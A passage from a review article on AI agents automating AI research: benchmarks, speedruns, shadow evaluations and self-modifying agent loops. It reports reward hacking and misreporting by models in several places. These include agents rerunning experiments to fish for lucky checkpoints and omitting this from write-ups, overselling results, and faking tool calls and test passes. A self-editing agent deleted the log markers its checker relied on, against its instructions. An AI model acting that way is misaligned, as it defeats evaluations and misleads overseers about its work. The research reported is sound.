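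| Speeding up Anthropic's training program | One researcher for four to eight hours | 4× | 52× |
| Teaching a small model mathematics | Best student in a graduate course | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning small models | Developers' own versions | 51.1 | 39.0 |
| Speedrun, counted in steps | Latest record claim | 2,600 | 2,726 |
| Speedrun, counted in minutes | Best entry of December 2025 | 2.1 | 19.7 |

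The most dramatic result is the 52-fold speed-up of Anthropic's training program. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged only about 3 times the original speed on the same test in May 2025. Because the task stayed the same, the two results are a useful comparison between models. However, the size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the original program was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training.

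*ATTUNE* (2026) shows how much an agent's gains depend on the program it starts with. Its agent uses a tuning skill to speed up working training programs, and software outside the agent rejects any change known to alter the training itself. On three models that Amazon uses in production, the agent's versions ran 1.7 times as fast on average. On Nvidia's benchmark programs, which had presumably received more expert attention, the gain was 7% to 26%.

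### The price of a one per cent improvement

A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same budget. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a program that took about 86 seconds. Two prolific contestants said that a 1% improvement took them around 16 hours, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and ran six agents, spending more than $10,000 in all. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At METR's rate, $3,000 buys about a 1.2% improvement from a human contestant, so even the best agents stopped being worth the money at roughly that point.

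The best agents were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make steady progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR retested their final programs. These agents had been keeping programs that scored well by chance. Any contest that keeps whatever scored best, as autoresearch does, is open to the same error.

These estimates are rough. The human cost comes from two interviews and an AI judge's guesses, and 70% to 90% of most agents' spending went on experiments that a better set-up could have made cheaper. METR thinks adjusting the agents' curves for this would change the horizon little, because the agents' progress flattened out. METR did not test a person working with an agent.

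Prime Intellect's May record saved 60 steps, or 2%, and used 14,000 chip-hours. At the price Rank and colleagues assume for an H100, that much compute would cost at least $35,000. If people can save steps as cheaply as they save seconds, they would have charged about $5,000 for the same improvement. Prime Intellect used chips that would otherwise have stood idle, so the record was a better deal than these figures suggest.

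On this evidence, step 3 holds when agents are compared with a specialist who has a few hours or days and a starting point that leaves plenty of room for improvement, but not yet when they are compared with a community that has spent years on the same problem. Fable 5 came much closer than earlier models, but METR has not published a cost comparison for it.

### What the people who set the problem know

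As with AlphaEvolve, choosing a good score takes expertise, and here people gained much of that expertise from agents' earlier attempts to cheat. During development, Si and colleagues' models several times changed the small language model so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation code and had it produce one token at a time.

Prime Intellect's rulebook has a similar history. Earlier agents had stopped runs at convenient moments or chosen how many samples to count. The August rules therefore require eight training runs from fixed random starting points, and an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand tries. If agents make thousands of tries, such a recipe could still pass by chance, unless they save the eight-run test for changes that already look promising.

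Nobody has given the same agents the same problem with a good score and a poor one, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of their success comes from the design of the score. The weak-to-strong study gives the best indication. Its researchers carefully prepared three tasks, and agents could still cheat on two of them. The resulting methods reached 0.97 where the score was sound and the agents could consult it freely, but ranged from 0.94 to worse than nothing on tasks they had not optimised for. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

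Agents have begun to do a little of that work too. The estimate of random variation between training runs in Prime Intellect's rulebook was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the estimate. In 42, it also discovered without a hint that repeating a training run from the same starting point gives a slightly different loss, and that comparing two recipes from one starting point can reveal smaller differences with the same compute. These agent runs cluster near the top of the results.

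## Two tests on research the systems had not seen

The contests in training small models had long public histories, so an agent could do well by reapplying ideas from its training data. Two tests from 2026 tried to remove that advantage. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had published too recently for the agents to know about. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results.

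### A training method to reinvent

Epoch's test, InnovationEval, compares agents with a human method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score for each attempt, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A failed program of 300 tokens may have only one wrong token, but the score doesn't identify it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the paper that introduced SDPO, points out that many tasks also return text, such as an error message. SDPO shows this text to the model and has it reconsider its attempt. If the program crashed because it read past the end of a list, the model will give the faulty token a lower probability. Training then teaches the model to do the same without seeing the error message. The method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

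*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. Each had to think of a new method, program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next, with no hint about SDPO. Epoch expressed the results as a share of SDPO's gain over the baseline, the same kind of ratio as the PGR in the weak-to-strong study. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have 15% of the gain.

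Sol's share was 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and a slow method can look good because it uses more computing. When Epoch compared scores reached in similar amounts of time and left out gains from reruns, the share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Epoch put Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye call its technique a failure.

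SDPO is a high standard for human performance because Epoch chose a method that had worked well enough to publish. Other researchers presumably spent similar effort on ideas that failed. Nobody gave a human researcher the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, so the test doesn't show how often a person would have matched SDPO.

### Gains from running the same thing again

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they were making little progress. Keeping the best of those runs inflates the result, as it did for some of METR's speedrun agents. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Epoch excluded gains of this kind.

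The agents' reasoning records show that both recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but can't say how far it was deliberate.

The write-ups also oversold the ideas. They described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the agents' own reasoning drew on. None of this was directly untrue, but a reader would have had to check the experiments to discover that the methods were unhelpful or already known, which takes up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

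### Agents that knew the method

Newer models came out before Epoch finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made the test different for them, because they only had to recall the method and make it work. In a separate experiment, Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain |
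| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had probably met the paper in training | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Had probably met the paper in training | Tried SDPO and abandoned it; final score below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had the full text of the paper | Below SDPO's |

Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO. Astra never mentioned SDPO, but it searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 gave up on its own version after several bad experiments, then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

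These runs count strongly against step 2, because no package for this one problem could be much more complete than the paper, and the agents that had it still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. A paper usually describes the version that worked and leaves out most of the failed settings, so some of the missing knowledge may never have been published. The agents received either no information or the whole paper. Giving them a single sentence suggesting that they use error messages would better test how small the missing piece can be.

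### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set no numerical target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an agent write its own conference paper on the central question of each. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study.

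One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes, without knowing the right answers for the new data. The design also had to use something particular to this kind of model. Kirgis and colleagues call the first project Personas and the second TabPFN, after one such model.

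The original authors wrote the questions and helped to set the budgets, but did not suggest an approach. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, rented GPUs and access to the open web. The researchers added the sixth day because both agents had finished with drafts that their own reviewer rated below acceptance. They also repaired a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable final draft.

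| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these reviewers had spent months on the questions the papers addressed, and neither score was close to acceptance. However, they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that others can check them.

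### Good engineering and early commitment

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers with code to reproduce every result. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, although the final papers cited far fewer works than the originals. The reviewers also found the first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Personas produced a minor finding that interested them. Training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, whereas training on harmful answers can.

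Both agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. Within ten hours they had dropped their most ambitious aims, and they never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. Days later, its own comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim.

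The TabPFN agent tried six approaches on small, artificial problems and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a huge leap, since six failures can't show that a seventh attempt would fail. The agent instead used an alarm based only on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

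The agents also received criticism from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the points that human reviewers made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed Personas, noticed that the hypotheses became less interesting as the agent discarded each one. Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal objections among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

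They left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn about time from people's writing and have little sense of how much an agent can do in an hour.

Unlike Epoch's agents, these agents did not inflate their results. Helper agents misreported findings five times, and the main agent caught the errors. One likely reason is that the agents had no score to raise by rerunning experiments. Some collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was itself close to reward hacking, since it is an easy way to finish a paper.

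Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. The model improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were weak and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing.

### Tuning and invention

The two tests cover three research problems between them. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers far more, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, but returns to automatic scoring. It is meant to reward new methods and not better settings, so an agent may edit only one part of a program, such as the rule that updates a model's weights. Shared settings, such as the amount of data in each training step, must stay within fixed ranges, and a limit on model size stops agents from winning with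 a bigger model.

The editable part must be just broad enough to allow every strong published method for the problem. To check this, Lyu and colleagues rebuilt those methods inside it and required each one to match its published performance. The agent receives the human methods, so copying the best one gains nothing.

For a measure with a natural maximum, such as accuracy, the score is

s = ((x − worst) / (max − worst))^γ

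where x is the agent's result and "worst" is the weakest human method's. The exponent γ is set so that the best human method scores 0.5. If the human methods range from 50% to 90% accuracy, γ is about 3.1, and an agent that reaches 92% scores 0.58. Each task has at least three settings, and its final score is the geometric mean across them. A method that scores 0.7 in two settings and 0.1 in the third gets only 0.37, below the best human method, although its ordinary average would be 0.5. This favours methods that work generally over those that fit one dataset.

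Lyu and colleagues found that current agents were far from reliably outperforming the human methods, and were better at tuning than at inventing. Giving them more attempts, computing or background information did not by itself solve this. The agents could combine familiar techniques, but were poor at choosing which experiments to run and at interpreting the results. The models tested on the full benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several releases old.

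Other studies suggest that agents can produce unusual ideas but seldom turn them into better results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, the best of three attempts for each pairing of model and task. Only three used a genuinely novel approach, while 16 exploited a loophole in the evaluation. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), GPT-5 explored more novel solutions to machine-learning competitions than human medal winners did. Among the human winners, novelty rose from 0.293 for bronze to 0.744 for gold. GPT-5's novelty did not lead to better results, whether it refined its unusual approaches or abandoned them.

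*ResearchGym* (2026), an earlier test similar to Epoch's, gave an agent the data and the older methods from published papers but withheld the papers' own methods. A GPT-5 agent beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the human result. It usually stopped improving after about nine hours, which is another sign that agents are rarely limited by time.

### Ordinary work at Epoch

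Much research consists of jobs less demanding than inventing a method. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

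On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Benchmarks of separate skills evidently miss many of these weaknesses because they supply the question and the method of checking. A model that overrates its own work is also a poor verifier for the kind of improvement described in step 4.

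### How much the failures prove

Three research problems are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators how likely the agents were to earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median answer was 30%. If that were the true rate, the agents would fail on both questions about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the rejections can't show that agents never succeed. How the agents failed is more informative, because the same habits appeared in the pilot runs and, for the most part, with a different model and scaffold.

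The models also change quickly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Owen and Bye judge that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. But Hong still found the habit of relying on first attempts in models released months after the shadow evaluations. Anthropic reports a similar problem in Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. The company's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the model as poorly calibrated about novelty and inclined to overrate small variations on existing work. That judgement comes from biology exercises, so it is only indirect evidence about AI research.

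It is harder to tell whether the researchers did enough to draw out the models' abilities. Two thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought a limited scaffold might explain a failure. A fault in OpenClaw wiped the TabPFN agent's working memory 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, though the papers were similarly poor. Kirgis and colleagues refined their main scaffold over several rounds but spent less effort on the Codex version. They also note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit affected Epoch's run, 2% is less than Anthropic's strongest system could achieve. Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's speedrun trials despite the limit.

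Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely, which matters because the team chose the questions, built the scaffold and interpreted the records. They also concede that faster AI progress may not depend on open-ended research of this kind, since developers might gain a great deal from agents that only improve a measured score.

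### Writing research judgement down

The failures all involve judgement about which idea deserves more work, when a result is strong enough, and which criticism matters. Step 2 would extend to open-ended research if an expert could put that judgement into a package.

Some of this knowledge is easy to write down. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend longer exploring, and barred them from starting the paper for 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged the rules but gradually stopped following them. They did the same with the length limits, and both papers would have broken the conference's nine-page rule. A package can fail because the agent stops following it, even when the advice is right.

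Kirgis and colleagues also tried a version of step 4. They gave Fable 5 the records of the pilot runs and asked it to improve the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules without addressing the main problems. This was one informal attempt, but it suggests that a model with poor research judgement may show the same weakness when it writes instructions for research.

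Short advice has worked where a score was available. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents given vague directions could test every idea against the score and judge it mostly by the result, so the advice only had to get them to explore different directions.

A written procedure can also make proposals more original. *IdeaScientist* (2026) divides the work so that one agent looks for gaps in the literature, another proposes ways to fill them and a third writes the proposal. Each added agent raised the novelty scores, and the weaker of the models tested gained more. Searching other fields for ideas, as well as the problem's own, raised the main novelty score by 5.3%. But a novel proposal may not work, as GPT-5's competition entries showed. It is also uncertain how well a model can recognise novelty. In *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, Wiggers (2026) introduces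 a benchmark for testing this, which the research institute Ai2 released in October.

*Scientist World* (2026) has the most direct evidence that some judgement can be taught, though by training rather than by instructions. The researchers trained a model to generate research ideas and tested it on ten papers it had not seen. For each paper they took one idea from the untrained model, one from a version fine-tuned on examples and one from a version also trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol then carried out all thirty ideas under identical conditions, with orders to implement each one faithfully. The difference in results therefore came from the ideas.

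The typical idea improved with training, but the ideas for some papers did not, and the results became more spread out. The sample was small, with one idea for each of ten papers. A wider spread would still be useful to a system that could run many ideas and keep the best, if it could reliably tell which was best. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but both final papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

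## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

Kirgis and colleagues had Fable 5 make one set of changes to improve their research scaffold, and no score measured whether the changes helped. Other teams run this step in a loop. An agent attempts some tasks, a model studies the results and edits the agent's instructions or code, and the system tests the new version. The scores help determine which version the model edits next. Step 4 assumes this kind of repeated testing, which the one-shot experiments on SkillsBench did not include.

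The loop works much like AlphaEvolve, except that it revises the agent itself. A better agent might then make better revisions, as step 5 requires.

People still control much of the process. They choose the tasks, write the verifier and set the rule for which versions to keep. Yang, interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), says people also still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The systems differ most in what they may edit: the text of a skill, the agent's code, the procedure that produces the edits, or a model's weights, though in most of them the weights never change.

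### Skills drawn from a successful run

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from ByteDance that writes its own skills. The agent runs on GPT-5.5 and first attempts a SkillsBench task without skills. It turns the record of a successful attempt into a skill, which the system checks before saving. The agent then attempts the same task five more times with the skill. It produced usable skills for 47 of 75 tasks.

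| | No skills | Human-written skills | Its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 47 tasks with a self-written skill | 74.9% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| All 75 tasks | 47.0% | 59.7% | 53.4% |

The agent's own skills beat the human-written ones in the first row, but that row includes only the 47 tasks that the agent could already solve at least some of the time. Without skills, it earned all its credit on those tasks (74.9% of 47 and 47.0% of 75 are both about 35) and none on the other 28. Human-written skills raised its score on those 28 tasks to about 24%.

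The agent's skills therefore made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time, while the human skills also helped it solve tasks it had never solved. This matches the arithmetic in step 3, where a zero chance of success stays at zero. An agent that learns only from its successes can't write a skill for a task it never solves.

In one task, the agent had to produce a controller that keeps a car at a set speed. It succeeded in two of five attempts without skills and in all five with its own skill, which contained the control equation, advice on tuning it and the file format that the verifier required. On a heating task, its score fell from 80% without skills to 20% with its own skill. The skill had preserved a calibration routine that suited the noise in the original run and sometimes failed in new ones.

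Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retesting a skill on the task it came from may overstate the gain. They inspected the skills and found no copied answers, though some contained file names or numerical ranges from the original run. On a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, the agent's own skills raised its score from 43% to 48%, while human-written skills raised it to 72%.

The skills also helped an agent that hadn't written them. Hermes, a different scaffold running the same model, scored 37.2% on the 75 tasks without skills, 48.0% with human-written skills and 51.9% with skills written by MUSE-Autoskill.

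### Skills built from documentation and self-written tests

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a successful run. It gives an agent only the task description, its working environment and access to public sources such as documentation and code repositories. The agent collects material for a skill and facts that could help check an answer, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. It writes up to four skills, and a separate session uses the facts to write tests. The agent then revises its skills for up to three rounds, searching again if a failure seems to come from missing knowledge. The official tests are used only for the final score.

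| What the agent had on SkillsBench | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Skills written in one pass from memory | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Skills from the best rival automatic method | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| Skills from OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Human-written skills | 44.5% | 44.8% |

This is the strongest support for step 4 among the studies of skills, because the automatic skills nearly match the human ones on average, though results vary by field. With Opus 4.6, OpenSkill scored 59.9% on software tasks, against 38.8% for human skills, but zero on manufacturing tasks, against 46.7%. SkillsBench is also public, so its answers could be online. Yan and colleagues removed its name and other identifying terms from the agent's searches to prevent leaks.

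An ablation tested what each part of the system contributed on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skill and 74.5% with skills that it wrote without outside material or tests. Adding outside material alone raised the lower score to 80.6%, adding self-written tests alone raised it to 80.8%, and adding both raised it to 82.7%. On this benchmark, most of the gain from outside material and tests came from undoing the harm of a poor skill.

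Manuals, failed tests and records of successful runs give the model information it lacked when it wrote one-shot skills from memory, which helps explain why those skills did so badly.

However, the agent's own tests were a weak substitute for a real verifier. Of 84 results, 58 passed the agent's tests, but only 33 of those earned any credit on the official tests. In a sample of 15 tasks, the agent's tests covered most of what the official tests checked. The checks they missed included some on quality that required expertise in the field.

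### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an agent built on a language model, because the value of a new tool depends on how the model uses it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

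Their first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few successors.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt 200 in all.
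5. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. In a separate search on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents could now view selected lines of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. Engineers were already building features like these into coding agents, so the search mostly found good practices that were already known.

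Keeping the weaker agents was useful. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents, in rounds 4 and 56. The system reached 39.7% on SWE-bench when it always edited the best agent so far, and 23.0% when it kept only the latest working version.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the finished agents to other models and tests:

| Search | Tested on | Model | First agent | Best agent |
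|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well to other models, especially a newer one, but the Polyglot agent did not. The Polyglot agent's code had more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model used to test agents in that search, but it raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each. Much of the Polyglot gain probably came from working around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

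On SWE-bench, the best agent was about as good as the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed systems. On Polyglot, it was far better than Aider, an open-source agent that people had developed against that benchmark for more than a year. These are fair human standards for 2025, although the rival agents' developers did not have two weeks of computing on these particular tasks, as the search did. A similar search might gain less today. METR found that elaborate scaffolds add little to models trained to work as agents, and Zhang and colleagues expect better models to need simpler scaffolds for tests like these.

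### An agent that defeated its own test

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system the task of fixing a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a made-up command and result instead of running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool call. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 2 and hid the checking code from the agent.

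One agent scored 1.67 with honest changes, which included deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it was still inventing tool calls. It had removed the log markers that the checker used to detect these calls, although its instructions said not to change the markers.

Agents cheated more often when they could see the checking code, but hiding it didn't prevent this case, because the agent could still edit the part of its own code that produced the evidence. A self-editing agent has this opportunity more often than AlphaEvolve does, since the code it may change can include the code that records its behaviour.

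### Eight days against two years of tuning

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, announced AIDE² in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs on a varied set of AI research tasks with measurable goals, such as raising a training program's score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code so that it achieves more within a fixed number of evaluations.

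Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog article about the release, reports that the search ran for eight days without human help and beat a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

The comparison with two years of tuning is impressive, but the experts probably spent part of that time working out what a research agent should look like, and the search could build on that work.

Gains on more ordinary targets have been smaller. Scale Labs had coding agents revise other agents in 105 experiments, using models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. On three benchmarks of tool use, the best combinations of model and scaffold improved on the starting agent by about 8% to 9% on average. The researchers picked the best version on one set of tasks and measured its gain on another, so picking a version that scored well by chance can't have inflated the gain.

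### Whether better agents make better edits

An agent that solves more tasks won't necessarily be better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating their search with the original agent making every edit. The search still found better agents, but the gains levelled off early.

| | Original agent makes every edit | Improved agents make the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, SWE-bench | 39.0% | 50.0% |
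| Best score, Polyglot subset | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) | 32.5% | 51.3% |

This is the best evidence that improvement in one round can help in the next. Each system used the same frozen model, so the better edits must have come from better code. Chance is an unlikely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench. The result also depends on the fact that the agents' tasks and the job of improving an agent are both programming. An agent that got better at answering questions about office documents might not get any better at editing itself.

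Weco AI ran a more direct test by having one of its discovered agents run the outer loop. The agent kept producing improvements that passed the acceptance test. But results varied so much in both loops, and repeated runs were so expensive, that *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* could not decisively distinguish the new agent from the strong one it replaced. The evidence is consistent with the new agent being a better improver or an equally good one.

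A third approach is to revise the improvement procedure itself. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that revises an agent's skills. The system diagnoses a failure, looks for similar cases, decides how many revisions to try, proposes an edit and carries it out. Each step follows its own instruction file, and every second round the system applies the same five steps to those files.

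To judge a procedure, they measure how much better the skills it produces are than the skill it started from:

P = (1/K) × Σ (U(s′ₖ) − U(s))

Here U is a skill's accuracy, s is the current skill and s′₁ to s′ₖ are its K revisions. The system then chooses the next skill to revise by U + 0.5P + 0.25N, where N is 1/(1 + the number of times it has already chosen that skill).

Suppose one skill has an accuracy of 0.50, the system has chosen it three times, and its revisions were no better on average. Its total is 0.50 + 0 + 0.0625 = 0.5625. A second skill has an accuracy of 0.46, the system has chosen it once, and its revisions gained 0.04 on average, so its total is 0.46 + 0.02 + 0.125 = 0.605. The system picks the second. Without the novelty term N, the first would lead by 0.50 to 0.48, so with these weights a skill's novelty can count for much more than its record of producing improvements.

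The tests used Gemma-4 31B, a Google model, with its weights frozen:

| | OfficeQA (office documents) | SealQA (search questions) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% | 92.3% |
| Hand-written skill | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Skill revised by a fixed procedure | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
| Skill and procedure both revised | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the last step, 6.4 points on OfficeQA, to the revised procedure. But their fixed version also tried only one revision per round, where the full system could try three, and it couldn't borrow ideas from other lines of skills. Some of the gain may come from the additional attempts. In another experiment, the full system ran for six rounds instead of five, with an extra update to its procedure, and scored 48.9% on OfficeQA, the same as the fixed version.

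Other researchers have also separated a system's present score from its ability to produce improvements. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. People fixed the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure that modifies them. The more a system can edit, the harder it is to tell which change caused an improvement.

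### Gain by round

An open-ended loop should continue to improve if it runs for longer. In the two studies of skills that varied the number of rounds, it did not:

| System and test | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSkill, SocialMaze | 82.7% (3 rounds) | 79.9% (5) | 78.0% (10) |
| MetaSkill-Evolve, OfficeQA | 48.9% (6 rounds) | 41.4% (12) | 39.8% (24) |
| MetaSkill-Evolve, SealQA | 44.1% (6 rounds) | 44.1% (12) | 43.2% (24) |
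| MetaSkill-Evolve, ALFWorld | 90.4% (6 rounds) | 90.4% (12) | 88.5% (24) |

After ten rounds, OpenSkill's skills scored below the 81.6% achieved with no skill. Yan and colleagues believe that the later revisions fitted the self-written tests too closely. The system also submits the last version instead of the best one, so a bad late revision can lower the final score.

MetaSkill-Evolve keeps the best version, but it still got worse on OfficeQA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to outdated instructions, because they allowed only three updates to the procedure however long the run lasted. In a 24-round run, the system used each version for eight rounds. Alternatively, it may have picked skills that scored well by chance on a small validation set, as some of METR's speedrun agents did with programs, and a longer run gave it more chances to do so. The experiment can't distinguish between the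 two explanations.

The searches that edit code kept improving for longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine found its best agent after round 56 of 80, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have brought further gains. AIDE² improved repeatedly during its run, but that alone doesn't show whether the gains were getting smaller. MUSE-Autoskill can't be compared on this point because its main experiment measures only one round of skill-writing.

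Better testing may explain part of the difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its strongest candidates on 200 real programming tasks, whereas OpenSkill relied on tests it had written itself. If so, the quality of the verifier limits how many rounds are worth running, and it may be best to stop a loop with a poor verifier after two or three. Good testing is also slow, which is one reason a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks.

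### Loops that retrain a model

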